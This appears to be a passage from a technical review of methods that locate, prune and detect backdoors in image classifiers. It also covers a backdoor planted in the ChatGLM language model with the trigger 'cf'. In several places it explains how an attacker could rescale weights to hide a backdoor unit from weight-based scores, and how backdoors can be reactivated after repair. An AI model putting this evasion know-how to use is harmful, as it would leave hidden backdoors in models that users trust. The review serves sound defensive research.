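Lipschitz constant of channel k in layer l ≤ ‖w_k‖ · σ(W_(l−1)) · … · σ(W_1)

Here w_k is the channel's weights, and ‖w_k‖ is the most they can magnify a change in the previous layer. The spectral norm σ(W_i) is the same quantity for all of layer i. ReLU never increases a difference, so it adds no factor. All channels in a layer share the factors from earlier layers, so ‖w_k‖ alone is enough to compare those channels.

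For a single neuron, ‖w_k‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For a channel, Zheng and colleagues first merge any batch normalisation into the filter, since it also scales the signal. They then arrange the filter as a matrix with one row per input channel and take its spectral norm as a quick approximation.

The threshold is the same as in the divergence test, u standard deviations above the layer's mean. Suppose a layer has 64 neurons with two incoming weights each:

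- 32 neurons have weights 0.24 and 0.32, which gives a score of 0.4.
- 31 neurons have weights 0.36 and 0.48, which gives 0.6.
- One neuron has weights 1.8 and 2.4, which gives 3.0.

The mean is 0.54 and the standard deviation is 0.33. With u = 3, the threshold is 0.54 + 3 × 0.33, or about 1.5, so the program prunes only the last neuron. The rule again works only if backdoor channels are rare in the layer.

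Zheng and colleagues tested ResNet-18 models with seven attacks on each of two datasets. On CIFAR-10, with u = 3, pruning lowered the average attack success rate from 98.72% to 2.81% and clean accuracy by 0.67 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, with u = 5, the success rate fell from 97.47% to 1.89% and accuracy by 1.04 points. The input-aware attack was the hardest to remove, and still succeeded 9.88% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.70% on Tiny-ImageNet. The calculation took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Zheng and colleagues report better average results than Adversarial Neuron Pruning, but the comparison is doubtful because that method has the same figures as another defence on three of the seven attacks in their CIFAR-10 table.

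The best threshold depends on the network. A value of u between 3 and 4 worked reasonably well on all the designs tested, but VGG-16 did best at about 9. The range of thresholds that removed the backdoor without damaging the network was narrowest for the clean-label attack, whose channels had less extreme scores.

A score calculated only from the weights also has a theoretical weakness, because different weights can describe the same network. In the toy classifier, the target logit contains the term 8 · ReLU(u − 1). Rewriting it as 1 · ReLU(8u − 8) changes no predictions, but it raises the unit's incoming weight, and with it the score, from 1 to 8. Conversely, an attacker could make a backdoor unit's score look normal by shrinking its incoming weights and enlarging its outgoing ones. The larger outgoing weights might then raise scores in the next layer, unless that is the final layer, which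 the method does not prune. Adversarial Neuron Pruning is unaffected because it changes weights by percentages, so h2 adds 4.16 to the target logit in either form.

### Mixed results in later tests

Other researchers have since tested both methods while presenting their own. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) confirmed the good results on BadNets and Blended in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) got much worse results when they repeated the comparison in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, and Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) got worse results again for Adversarial Neuron Pruning in *CL-Guard*. The table shows the attack success rates remaining on CIFAR-10, first for BadNets and then for Blended. The last two rows come from PreAct-ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that applies batch normalisation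 before each convolution.

| Test by | Network | Clean data available | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Channel Lipschitzness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | ResNet-18 | 1% | 0.5, 0.5 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 1% | 1.1, 0.9 | 1.3, 1.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 5% | 5.9, 84.9 | 77.5, 99.7 |
| Xiao and colleagues | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 10% | 86.2, 95.8 | not tested |

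The network's design probably contributes to the failures. Lin and colleagues suggest that channel Lipschitzness fails because it can merge batch normalisation with a convolution only when the two come in the right order. A shortage of clean data can't explain the failures, since the defenders in the last two rows had more of it.

The choice of settings is another likely cause. Li and colleagues tuned each defence's settings for best performance against different attacks, while the two less favourable tests used the recommended settings of BackdoorBench, a public toolkit for comparing attacks and defences. In the test by Xiao and colleagues, Adversarial Neuron Pruning also lowered accuracy on the BadNets model from 91.7% to 58.4%, so it evidently removed many units the network needed. The recommended settings are closer to what a buyer with a suspect model would use.

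### Units that change most during unlearning

Lin and colleagues let training itself find the sensitive weights. Their method begins with "clean unlearning", which trains the network in reverse, raising the loss on clean images until accuracy falls to about 10% on CIFAR-10. It then measures how far each unit's weights have moved:

weight change of unit k = Σ |weight after − weight before|

The sum runs over all the unit's weights. If the weights go from 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 to 0.9, −0.1 and 0.1, the unit's change is 0.4 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. Units with the largest changes are the suspected backdoor units.

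Lin and colleagues unlearned the same backdoored models on clean images and, separately, on triggered images. Unlearning on triggered images removes the backdoor, and largely the same units changed most in both cases, which is why the units that change most during clean unlearning are suspect. A defender can therefore obtain a similar ranking from clean images alone. During clean unlearning, these units also became more active on triggered images.

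This measure should work best on backdoor units that are at least slightly active on clean images. Neither reverse training nor fine-tuning on clean images would change the weights of the toy unit h2. In the networks that Lin and colleagues examined, the units that changed most tended to be active on clean images and even more active on triggered ones. The measure therefore targets a different kind of unit from the dormant ones that Fine-Pruning removes.

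The full defence goes back to the original network and selects the 15% of units with the largest changes. Of all the weights in those units, it zeroes the 70% that changed most. Because some of the selected units also serve the ordinary task, zeroing individual weights does less damage than removing whole units. Fine-tuning on clean data, with a penalty on large gradients, then restores accuracy. Lin and colleagues chose this penalty because units in backdoored models had larger gradients than those in clean models, and because ordinary fine-tuning brought back part of the backdoor.

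The defender needs 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. The table gives the remaining attack success rates for three attacks that defeated the earlier methods. LF restricts its trigger to smooth, low-frequency patterns, and SSBA hides a different trigger in each image.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Channel Lipschitzness | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 84.9 | 99.7 | 2.6 |
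| LF | 55.0 | 99.2 | 2.6 |
| SSBA | 60.2 | 68.1 | 1.7 |

Accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points on these three. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same attacks succeeded at most 2.3% of the time after the defence.

Fine-tuning does not explain why these backdoors disappeared, because the Blended attack still succeeded 96% of the time when Lin and colleagues used fine-tuning alone. Zeroing the selected weights brought the success rate to 0% before any retraining, though it also reduced accuracy from 93.5% to 82.7%. The backdoor clearly depended on some of those weights, but zeroing so many at once gives little information about which ones. The section "How often do these measures name the right units?" looks at the ranking more closely. The defence was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data, possibly because the backdoor units then change less.

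### Large weights with little use on clean images

Another sign is the size of a unit's weights compared with its usefulness. Training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks weights that do not help lower the loss, so a filter with large weights should matter to the network. Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor filter breaks this pattern because it contains extra weights that serve only the backdoor. They treat a filter as suspicious if its weights are larger than its contribution to clean accuracy justifies.

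They measure that contribution by ablation, as the rise in the clean loss when the filter is set to zero. In several backdoored ResNet-18 models, most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters with the same contribution. To use this for pruning, they learn a mask for each filter by minimising

L(m · w) + λ · Σ ‖w_k‖ · m_k

where ‖w_k‖ is the size of filter k's weights. The second term charges a price for each filter in proportion to its size. Suppose two filters contribute equally little on clean images, but one has weights three times as large. The downward push on its mask is also three times as strong, so it reaches a pruning threshold first.

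This penalty is enough for classical attacks such as BadNets. Some newer attacks produce backdoor filters with small weights, which are hard to tell from filters that do nothing. For these, Li and colleagues first train the network to increase its error on clean images while shrinking its weights. This weakens the clean filters faster than the backdoor filters, so the backdoor filters stand out more. They then learn the masks on the weakened network.

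To protect useful filters, a separate search on the original network starts every mask at 1 and raises it towards 2 as far as clean accuracy allows. The method adds the two sets of masks and prunes the filters with the lowest totals. The experiments removed 30 filters from each model, using 500 clean images from CIFAR-10.

On seven common attacks, including BadNets and Blended, at most 3.64% of triggered images still received the target label. The remaining attack success rates were mixed for the three hardest attacks, which work on the network's internal features or learn a nearly invisible trigger during training.

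| Attack | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Channel Lipschitzness | Magnitude-based pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FC | 77.4 | 65.9 | 1.9 |
| DFST | 19.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |
| LIRA | 21.3 | 60.6 | 9.7 |

For DFST, magnitude-based pruning removed no more of the backdoor than Adversarial Neuron Pruning did, but it left accuracy at 94.8%, compared with 91.2% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Pruning also worked less well when less of the training data was poisoned. With 250 poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set, BadNets still succeeded 10.4% of the time after pruning, and its all-to-all version succeeded 44.4% of the time.

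As with channel Lipschitzness, an attacker could disguise a filter by rescaling its weights.

### A mask and its inverse

The masks so far keep the units that a network needs for clean images and mark the rest as suspect. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, also test whether the suspect units can produce a backdoor on their own. They learn two masks together. One keeps the clean units and removes the backdoor units, and its inverse does the opposite. Units that serve both tasks stay in both versions of the network.

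Two learned numbers between 0 and 1 control each channel. The number s says whether the channel is shared, and a says which task it serves if it isn't. In simplified form, treating a as exactly 0 or 1, the masks are

mask = a + s · (1 − a), inverse mask = (1 − a) + s · a

| Channel | a | s | Mask | Inverse mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backdoor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

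Training starts by finding masks that let the first version of the network classify clean images correctly but not the inverse version. The program then searches for a small change to each clean image that makes the full network give a new answer and the inverse network give the same one. The inverse network lacks the clean units, so the change tends to work through the backdoor and can stand in for the missing trigger. Finally, the program updates the masks so that the first version classifies the altered images correctly. A channel is suspicious if the inverse network can't reproduce these mistakes without it, but clean images can still be classified correctly without it.

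Dunnett and colleagues ran 288 tests, covering every combination of eight attacks, four network designs, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The table shows median results in per cent for three amounts of clean data. The accuracy columns give the reduction in clean accuracy.

| Clean images per class | Attack success, Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Attack success, invertible masks | Accuracy reduction, Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Accuracy reduction, invertible masks |
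|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.4 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 6.5 |

The older method often preserved accuracy but left much of the backdoor in place, whereas the new one removed more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy considerably. With two images per class, that loss of accuracy may be too large for a buyer who isn't sure the model is poisoned. The masks also did relatively well at restoring the right answer on triggered images. A low attack success rate doesn't guarantee this, because a repaired network can still choose another wrong class.

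Blended and SSBA were still among the more difficult attacks. Dunnett and colleagues also adapted the masks to vision transformers, which are image models that do not rely on convolutions. This worked for two attacks, but the input-aware attack still succeeded about 70% of the time, however many clean images were available.

### Keeping only the units that clean images need

CL-Guard, the method of Xiao and colleagues, identifies the units that matter most for clean images and treats all the others as potentially dangerous, rather than looking for backdoor units directly. Xiao and colleagues describe the selection as gradient-based. It starts from the network's output and works backwards, dividing credit among the units in each layer according to their contributions.

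For each clean image, the top quarter of a layer's units count as important and the next quarter as secondary. The program grades each unit for each class, based on how often the unit received each grade on that class's images. The unit's final grade is its highest for any class. About 30% of the units usually end up as important. The program adds randomly selected secondary units until it has 60% of the network. It tries several selections and keeps the one with the best accuracy.

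The final grading step could leave some backdoor units in the critical set. Xiao and colleagues note that a backdoor unit can be very active on genuine images of the target class. If such a unit counts as important for that class, the rule also counts it as important for the whole model. They accept this risk and rely on retraining to weaken any backdoor units that remain.

Retraining has two stages and needs clean data equal to 10% of the training set. The first stage switches off the non-critical units and trains the rest. The second gradually brings back selected weights to recover accuracy, using another version of the network to help choose them.

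On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average success rate of 11 attacks to 2.58% and hardly changed average accuracy. The improvement was largest on attacks such as TrojanNet, which optimises its trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. TrojanNet's success rate fell to 3.8%, compared with 87.9% after Fine-Pruning and 99.99% after Adversarial Neuron Pruning. SIG's success rates after the same three defences were 0.5%, 42.2% and 72.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the defence reduced the average success rate of nine attacks to 2.11%, but accuracy fell by nearly five percentage points.

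Much of this success may come from the retraining. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the critical units with randomly chosen ones, the defence removed backdoors less effectively and lost more accuracy. Choosing units by their importance on clean images therefore helps, but it does not identify the backdoor units, because the method always puts 40% of the units outside the critical set, even in a network with no backdoor.

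## How often do these measures name the right units?

In the experiments so far, researchers judged pruning mainly by how much it lowered the attack success rate. That rate shows whether the backdoor still works, but not whether the pruned units were responsible for it. Checking whether they were requires models in which researchers already know which units are responsible.

### Removing a backdoor without locating it

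In the toy classifier, a defender can stop the attack by removing h2 alone or by removing both h2 and h1, even though h1 is healthy. In a real network, any method that removes enough units will eventually break the backdoor, however poor its ranking. The experiments in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) therefore stop pruning once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%, since heavier pruning removes the backdoor but makes the model unusable. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) reports such a failure when Fine-Pruning is used against its backdoor. Clean accuracy and the attack success rate both stayed high for a long time, then fell sharply together.

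Pruning can also ruin a network's clean accuracy without lowering the attack success rate. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) used channel Lipschitzness to prune a CIFAR-10 model with the WaNet backdoor. Clean accuracy fell to 10.23%, about chance level, and the attack success rate was 100%. The pruned network evidently gave the target label to almost every image.

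Another possibility is that pruning blocks the backdoor at one layer and leaves the rest of it in place. The signal from a trigger passes through many layers, so removing the right units in one layer may be enough to block it. Iwahana and colleagues pruned the last hidden layer of a BadNets model trained on GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.30%, while accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. When they fine-tuned the pruned network on clean images, the attack success rate returned to 98.81%. Clean images cannot teach a network to respond to a trigger, so most of the backdoor must have survived the pruning.

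Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that backdoors survived in models repaired with several existing defences, and that adding a tiny perturbation to the original trigger could reactivate them. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also warns that a very low attack success rate does not prove that a defence has eliminated the backdoor.

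### A database of planted backdoors

BDefects4NN, the source of the criticality score in the first section, is a database of 1,654 image classifiers with backdoors in known units. Xiao and colleagues built it from three datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB), four networks (VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34) and four attacks. The attacks are BadNets; Blended; TrojanNN, which designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons; and SRA, which replaces part of a healthy network with a separately trained backdoor network.

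For each combination, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took a healthy network and ranked the units in each layer by their contribution to predictions on clean images of the target class.
2. They divided each ranking into consecutive groups, from the most to the least important units. The groups came in four sizes: one or two units per layer ("narrow"), 5% of each layer, 10% and 20%. This gave 55 groups in total.
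3. They planted a backdoor in one group at a time. For the three poisoning attacks, they trained only that group and the network's final classification layer on poisoned data, and froze everything else. For SRA, they swapped in the backdoor network and cut its connections to the other units.
4. They switched off the group and kept the model only if the attack success rate fell by more than 50 points.
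5. They recorded how much each planted unit contributed to the network's output on triggered images.

The 48 combinations produced 2,640 candidates, and about 63% of them passed the test in step 4. In the retained models, the attack succeeded 99.28% of the time on average, and clean accuracy was 7.23 points lower than in healthy models.

Ordinary poisoning cannot provide a list of the units that carry the backdoor, because training may change every weight in the network. Xiao and colleagues give this as their reason for not using the TrojAI models. The TrojAI organisers recorded which models contain a backdoor but not which units carry it.

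### The weighted Jaccard score

To compare the planted units with the units that a method selects, Xiao and colleagues use a weighted Jaccard score:

score = (Σ r_i over the correctly selected units) · |F| / |F ∪ L|

F is the set of planted units, L is the set of selected units, and F ∪ L is the set of units in either. The weight r_i is planted unit i's share of the total contribution recorded in step 5, so the weights add to 1. A perfect selection scores 1, and a selection with no correct units scores 0.

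Suppose a network has four planted units of equal weight, and a method selects four units, two of them correctly. The correct units have a combined weight of 0.5. The planted and selected sets together contain 4 + 4 − 2 = 6 different units, so the score is 0.5 × 4 / 6 = 0.33. The score is below one half because both the two missed units and the two false alarms lower it. If the two correct units carried 80% of the weight, the score would be 0.8 × 4 / 6 = 0.53.

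Selecting units at random scores above zero, and the score rises with the size of the backdoor. If the backdoor occupies 20% of each layer, selecting 20% of each layer at random finds a fifth of the planted units on average and scores about 0.2 / (2 − 0.2), or 11%.

### Scores on CIFAR-10

Xiao and colleagues tested three methods from the previous sections and three others. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a likely trigger and looks for units whose activation rises when the trigger is present. SLICER ranks units by their contribution to predictions on clean images and flags the lowest as suspicious. The mutation testing tool deepmufl alters the network in various ways and tests how each altered copy performs. The table gives the mean scores in per cent over the four networks. The last row is a calculated estimate for selecting the right number of units at random in every layer.

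| Method | Narrow | 5% | 10% | 20% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Lipschitzness | 81.8 | 39.1 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 41.80 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 34.3 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 34.2 | 36.05 |
| Low contribution on clean data (SLICER) | 4.6 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 12.48 |
| Mutation testing (deepmufl) | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 7.23 |
| Activation difference under a reconstructed trigger (Neural Cleanse) | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 5.97 |
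| Fine-Pruning | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.31 |
| Random selection | under 1 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 11.1 | about 5 |

If all planted units had equal weight, a score of 41.80% would mean that about 59% of the selected units were correct, and the score for Adversarial Neuron Pruning would mean about 53% were. Even the best methods therefore selected many healthy units.

Channel Lipschitzness finds narrow backdoors very well, but its score falls from 81.83% on these to 18.80% on the largest, which is not far above chance. This is probably because a backdoor confined to one or two units per layer needs unusually large weights in those units, while one spread over more units does not. Adversarial Neuron Pruning is much less sensitive to the backdoor's size.

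Low contribution on clean data is the closest of these measures to the ablation scores described earlier. It did better than chance on average, but its performance depended heavily on the attack. On ResNet-18, it found almost none of the units in narrow BadNets backdoors, and it scored 29.64 points higher for SRA, which separates the planted units from the ordinary task, than for BadNets. Adversarial Neuron Pruning instead scored an average of 21.9 points lower for SRA than for BadNets. A defender who doesn't know the attack therefore can't tell which ranking to trust.

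Scores also depended on the network's design and were about 2.2 times as high for the VGG networks as for the ResNets. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the ResNets' skip connections, which carry signals past some of the layers, make the planted units harder to find.

A repeat of the test on 94 VGG-13 models used three further attacks, two designed to be stealthier (including DFST) and the third the clean-label attack SIG. Channel Lipschitzness still scored between 73% and 77% on narrow backdoors. When the backdoor occupied 5% of each layer, Channel Lipschitzness scored 3.4% on DFST and 7.0% on SIG, while Adversarial Neuron Pruning scored 17.1% and 32.9%.

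The methods also differ in speed. Channel Lipschitzness took an average of 6 seconds per model on CIFAR-10 and Adversarial Neuron Pruning took 389 seconds, while mutation testing took over six hours.

### Repairing the selected units

Xiao and colleagues then pruned the units that each method selected. For comparison, they also pruned exactly the planted units, as a perfect method would. The table shows how many points each repair lowered the attack success rate and clean accuracy, averaged over the four CIFAR-10 networks.

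| Units selected by | Narrow: attack success | Narrow: accuracy | 20%: attack success | 20%: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 95.3 | 0.0 | 94.8 | 45.8 |
| Channel Lipschitzness | 94.9 | 0.4 | 27.2 | 54.0 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 80.3 | 9.4 | 78.2 | 35.1 |
| Low contribution on clean data | 18.9 | 0.5 | 47.1 | 36.1 |
| Mutation testing | 29.0 | 3.0 | 36.6 | 53.6 |
| Activation difference | 54.4 | −0.2 | 12.0 | 1.3 |
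| Fine-Pruning | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.8 |

Across all six methods and four sizes, pruning lowered the attack success rate by 39.54 points and clean accuracy by 15.29 points. Xiao and colleagues conclude that accurate localisation helps with repair, and the best-scoring methods did generally remove more of the backdoor.

For the largest backdoors, removing exactly the planted units still lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 points, depending on the network. The networks evidently also relied heavily on those units to process ordinary inputs. The units carried the backdoor, but as a group they do not meet the usual definition of backdoor units.

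Fine-tuning only the selected units avoided this drawback. With perfect knowledge of the largest backdoors, it lowered the attack success rate by 90.2 points and raised accuracy by 2.3. Fine-tuning the units selected by channel Lipschitzness gave almost the same result, lowering the attack success rate by 83.2 points and raising accuracy by 2.0, although probably only about a third of those units were planted. The choice of units still mattered, because fine-tuning those selected by mutation testing lowered the attack success rate by only 37.0 points.

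Neural Cleanse scored only 21% on narrow backdoors in VGG-13, yet pruning the units it selected lowered the attack success rate by 84.8 percentage points. It examines a single layer, and removing the planted units there interrupted the backdoor signal. Fine-tuning the same units lowered the rate by only 1.6 points. Xiao and colleagues attribute the small drop to the many planted units in other layers, which neither repair had touched, and say these units could still be dangerous if someone reuses parts of the network.

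### How realistic is the benchmark?

The test made localisation easier than it would be in practice. Xiao and colleagues told each method how many units to select in each layer. A defender doesn't know this number and has to use a threshold, which might select too many units or none. The scores also come only from poisoned models, so they don't measure how many units a method would wrongly select in a healthy one.

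Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse were at a disadvantage because they selected units only from the penultimate layer, while the backdoors spanned the whole network. In VGG-13, that layer contains 512 of the 2,944 filters. If all planted units had equal weight, a perfect selection in that layer alone would score about 17% on the largest backdoors, and a random selection about 3%. Fine-Pruning scored 2.09% on them, so choosing dormant units was no better than chance even within that layer.

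The repair figures are less fair to Fine-Pruning, which could remove at most 20% of the layer here but had to remove more than two-thirds in its original experiments. Xiao and colleagues also planted backdoors in units of every rank, not just the dormant ones that Fine-Pruning targets, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

The benchmark includes only models that passed the test in step 4, which ensures that each backdoor depends on the planted units. It therefore provides little evidence about backdoors that are spread more widely. Over a third of the candidates failed the test, including nearly half of those on CIFAR-100. Because the final layer was also trained, some of the discarded backdoors may have worked by combining signals from units outside the chosen group.

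Even in the models that passed, the planted units did not work alone. Switching them off lowered the attack success rate by 88.79 points on average, but switching off all the other units also lowered it, by an average of 70.96 points on GTSRB for BadNets, Blended and TrojanNN. Xiao and colleagues explain that a network without most of its units can no longer recognise images, including the trigger, and clean accuracy did fall by 91.22 points. In the toy classifier, h2 would also fail without the earlier units that supply its signal u. The explanation is plausible, but it means that the planted units, which the researchers trained, are only some of the units the backdoor needs.

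The largest backdoors are also unrealistic because they damage the model so much that a buyer would probably reject it after an ordinary accuracy test. On CIFAR-10, VGG-13 models with narrow backdoors averaged 91.54% accuracy on clean data, but those with the largest backdoors averaged only 62.67%.

Xiao and colleagues compared their models, which have planted backdoors, with fully poisoned ones. Attack success rates differed by an average of 0.59 points, and clean accuracy was 1.92 points lower in the models with planted backdoors. For BadNets on VGG-13, they also measured how much the trigger changed the units' activations and how much the units' Lipschitz scores changed. They report similar relative changes in both kinds of model, averaging 1.22 and 1.20. These results support using planted backdoors as a stand-in for ordinary poisoning, but the unit comparison covers only one attack on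 one network.

### Lane detection and a language model

Xiao and colleagues also tried two applications outside image classification. They could test only Fine-Pruning on these because the other methods did not apply directly.

One of the models tested was LaneATT, which finds road lanes for self-driving cars. Its ResNet-18 had a backdoor planted in 10% of its units, with two traffic cones as the trigger. The average angle between the correct and predicted driving directions was 0.6 on clean images and 24.8 on images with the cones. Fine-Pruning had a localisation score of 4.10%. Pruning the units it selected reduced the angle by 8.51, and fine-tuning them instead reduced it by 7.49, so about two-thirds of the error remained either way.

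The other was ChatGLM, a language model with six billion parameters. They trained it to classify film reviews as positive or negative, but to answer "negative" whenever a review contained the meaningless word "cf". The backdoor was in a random 10% of the neurons in each attention layer, which combines information from different words. The model classified 95.29% of clean reviews correctly, and the attack succeeded 99.70% of the time.

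Fine-Pruning examined only the last attention layer and scored 0.26%. Even a perfect selection would have scored low, because most of the planted neurons were in other layers. Pruning the selected neurons changed almost nothing, and the attack still succeeded 99.63% of the time. Fine-tuning them could reduce the attack success rate to zero, but it also reduced clean accuracy to zero. Judged by attack success alone, this would count as a perfect repair, even though the method had located almost none of the backdoor.

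### Units identified by their response to the trigger

Other researchers do not yet appear to have reused the BDefects4NN database. Its *Database Organization* page offers a direct download only for the ResNet-18 models backdoored with BadNets on CIFAR-10, and readers must email for the rest of the roughly 100 gigabytes.

Iwahana and colleagues took a different approach that works with ordinarily poisoned models. They used the real trigger to create a reference list, then checked how well defences without the trigger could reproduce it. Their reference measure, which Zheng and colleagues introduced along with channel Lipschitzness, is the trigger-activated change:

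change in unit i = average over clean images x of [h_i(x with trigger) − h_i(x)]

In the toy classifier, this is 1 for h2 and 0 for h1 and h3. Iwahana and colleagues measured the overlap between the units with the largest changes and the units that each defence ranked highest, in the last hidden layer only. The overlap was often low for existing defences, including the weight-change ranking of Lin and colleagues, which uses clean unlearning. The most consistent of the older methods was Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, which also uses unlearning. It ranked many of the right units near the top on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but few on Tiny-ImageNet.

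Iwahana and colleagues propose estimating the changes the trigger causes without using the trigger itself. For each class, they calculate the smallest shift in the last hidden layer's activations that would move every clean image into that class. They use the shift for the target class as their estimate.

On the clean image in the toy classifier, the target logit is 2 below the other. The smallest combined shift in the three hidden units that closes this gap changes h1 by +0.05, h2 by +0.21 and h3 by −0.08. The backdoor unit, h2, ranks first even though it is inactive on this image, because its large outgoing weight means that changing it affects the gap more than changing h1 or h3 by the same amount. But an attacker can hide h2 by replacing 8 · ReLU(u − 1) with the equivalent ReLU(8u − 8). The shifts then become +0.29, +0.14 and −0.43, and h2 ranks last.

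On the real networks, the estimate overlapped more with the reference than the existing methods did, at least among the highest-ranked units. The reference is only a guide to which units carry the backdoor, because a unit can respond strongly to the trigger yet have little influence on the network's answer.

Pruning remained unreliable even with a better ranking. When Iwahana and colleagues used their own estimate to prune the last hidden layer, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 still averaged 46.02% over six attacks. Their full defence instead uses the estimate to fine-tune the network to give the right answer even when they add the shift to the activations, which lowered the average to 2.43%.

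The older defences also ranked differently on removal than on localisation. Fine-Pruning had the worst localisation score in BDefects4NN, but in this comparison it left an average attack success rate of 19.57% on CIFAR-10, compared with 29.33% for channel Lipschitzness and 49.34% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Here, Fine-Pruning included 50 rounds of fine-tuning on clean data, which could repair units it had not identified.

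Two defences that do not try to identify backdoor units did even better on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network so that small changes to its weights do little harm, and left an average attack success rate of 2.02%. SAU trains the network to resist adversarial changes to its inputs, and left a rate of 1.14%. On GTSRB, however, the rates were 34.09% for FT-SAM and 0.09% for SAU.

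## Can evidence from units show that a whole model is poisoned?

The localisation scores in the previous section came only from models that researchers had deliberately poisoned. A buyer first has to decide whether a model is poisoned, and finding its most suspicious unit doesn't settle this because even a healthy network has one. If the scores of ResNet-18's 4,810 units followed a normal distribution, about six would lie more than three standard deviations above the mean by chance. A detector therefore needs a reference for how extreme the top unit of a healthy network usually is.

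The most direct way to learn how high scores get in healthy networks is to train several of the same design on similar data and record the highest score in each. Suppose a defender has 20 such networks and flags a new one only if its top score exceeds all 20. If the new network is also healthy, each of the 21 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. But a defender who could train 20 comparable networks would have little reason to download one. Most detectors therefore compare the classes within the suspect model, or test whether its suspicious units can override the model's classification of ordinary images.

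### Driving one neuron at a time

Ablation cannot expose a backdoor unit that is already at zero on clean images. Artificial Brain Stimulation, the detector that Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) presented in *ABS*, raises each neuron's activation instead. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run one clean image of each class through the network and record every activation.
2. Choose a neuron, hold the other neurons in its layer at their recorded values, vary its activation and record the output for each class.
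3. For each class, calculate the lift, which is the highest output reached minus the recorded output. Keep the smallest lift over all images from other classes, because a trigger has to work on any image.
4. Score the neuron by the gap between its largest lift and its second largest.
5. For the top-scoring neurons, search for an input pattern that drives the neuron to the level that produced the lift. Flag the model if the pattern sends all the clean images to the same class.

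Suppose neuron A lifts class 0 by 9 and class 7 by 8, while neuron B lifts class 0 by 6 and no other class by more than 1. A scores 1 and B scores 5. The rule ranks B higher because A probably detects a feature that both classes share. Liu and colleagues found a healthy neuron like A in a CIFAR-10 network.

The toy classifier shows why step 5 is necessary. On the clean image, the target logit is 1 and the correct logit is 3. Raising h2 from 0 to 0.25 makes them equal, since 1 + 8 × 0.25 = 3, but so does raising h1 from 0.5 to 1.5. Raising either neuron further makes the classifier choose the target class. The trigger raises h2 without changing the other units, whereas h1 would normally reach 1.5 only if the image contained strong evidence for the target class. Liu and colleagues likewise expect that no pattern can raise a healthy neuron to the required level on every image, because its activation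 is tied to those of other neurons.

In a network with ReLU units, the curve in step 2 is made of straight segments, so a program could calculate every bend exactly. But the number of bends can grow exponentially with the number of later layers, and the exact calculation took hours on a ResNet. Liu and colleagues therefore sample the curve, adding points wherever three neighbouring samples do not lie on a line. They also stagger the sampling points of different classes, so that a bend in one class's curve can lead to extra samples around a narrow peak in another's.

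The tests covered 177 poisoned and 144 healthy models, across seven network designs and six datasets. With one image per class, the method detected over 90% of the poisoned models in most settings, and all of them in many. It also found suspicious behaviour in at least one of 30 downloaded models of unknown status.

The method assumes that a single neuron is enough to raise the target class. If eight units each added 1 to the toy classifier's target logit, a program would have to raise one unit to 2 for the target class to tie, although the real trigger raises that unit only to 1. The search for an input pattern might therefore fail. Liu and colleagues write that the method could be extended to groups of neurons, but the number of combinations would be much larger.

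### Reconstructing a trigger for each class

Neural Cleanse, by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), begins with the classes and turns to units only afterwards. A backdoor gives every image a short cut to the target class, so a smaller change should be enough to push images into that class than into any other. For each class, an optimiser looks for the smallest such change. It replaces an image x with

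x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where Δ is a pattern and m is a mask that determines how much of each pixel the pattern covers. The optimiser minimises the error in reaching the chosen class plus a penalty on the total size of m. It adjusts the penalty so that the pattern sends more than 99% of clean images to that class.

The detector then checks whether one class has an unusually small pattern. It calculates an anomaly index:

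index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where MAD is the median of the sizes' distances from their own median. The constant puts the index on the scale of standard deviations for normally distributed data. A class counts as poisoned if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

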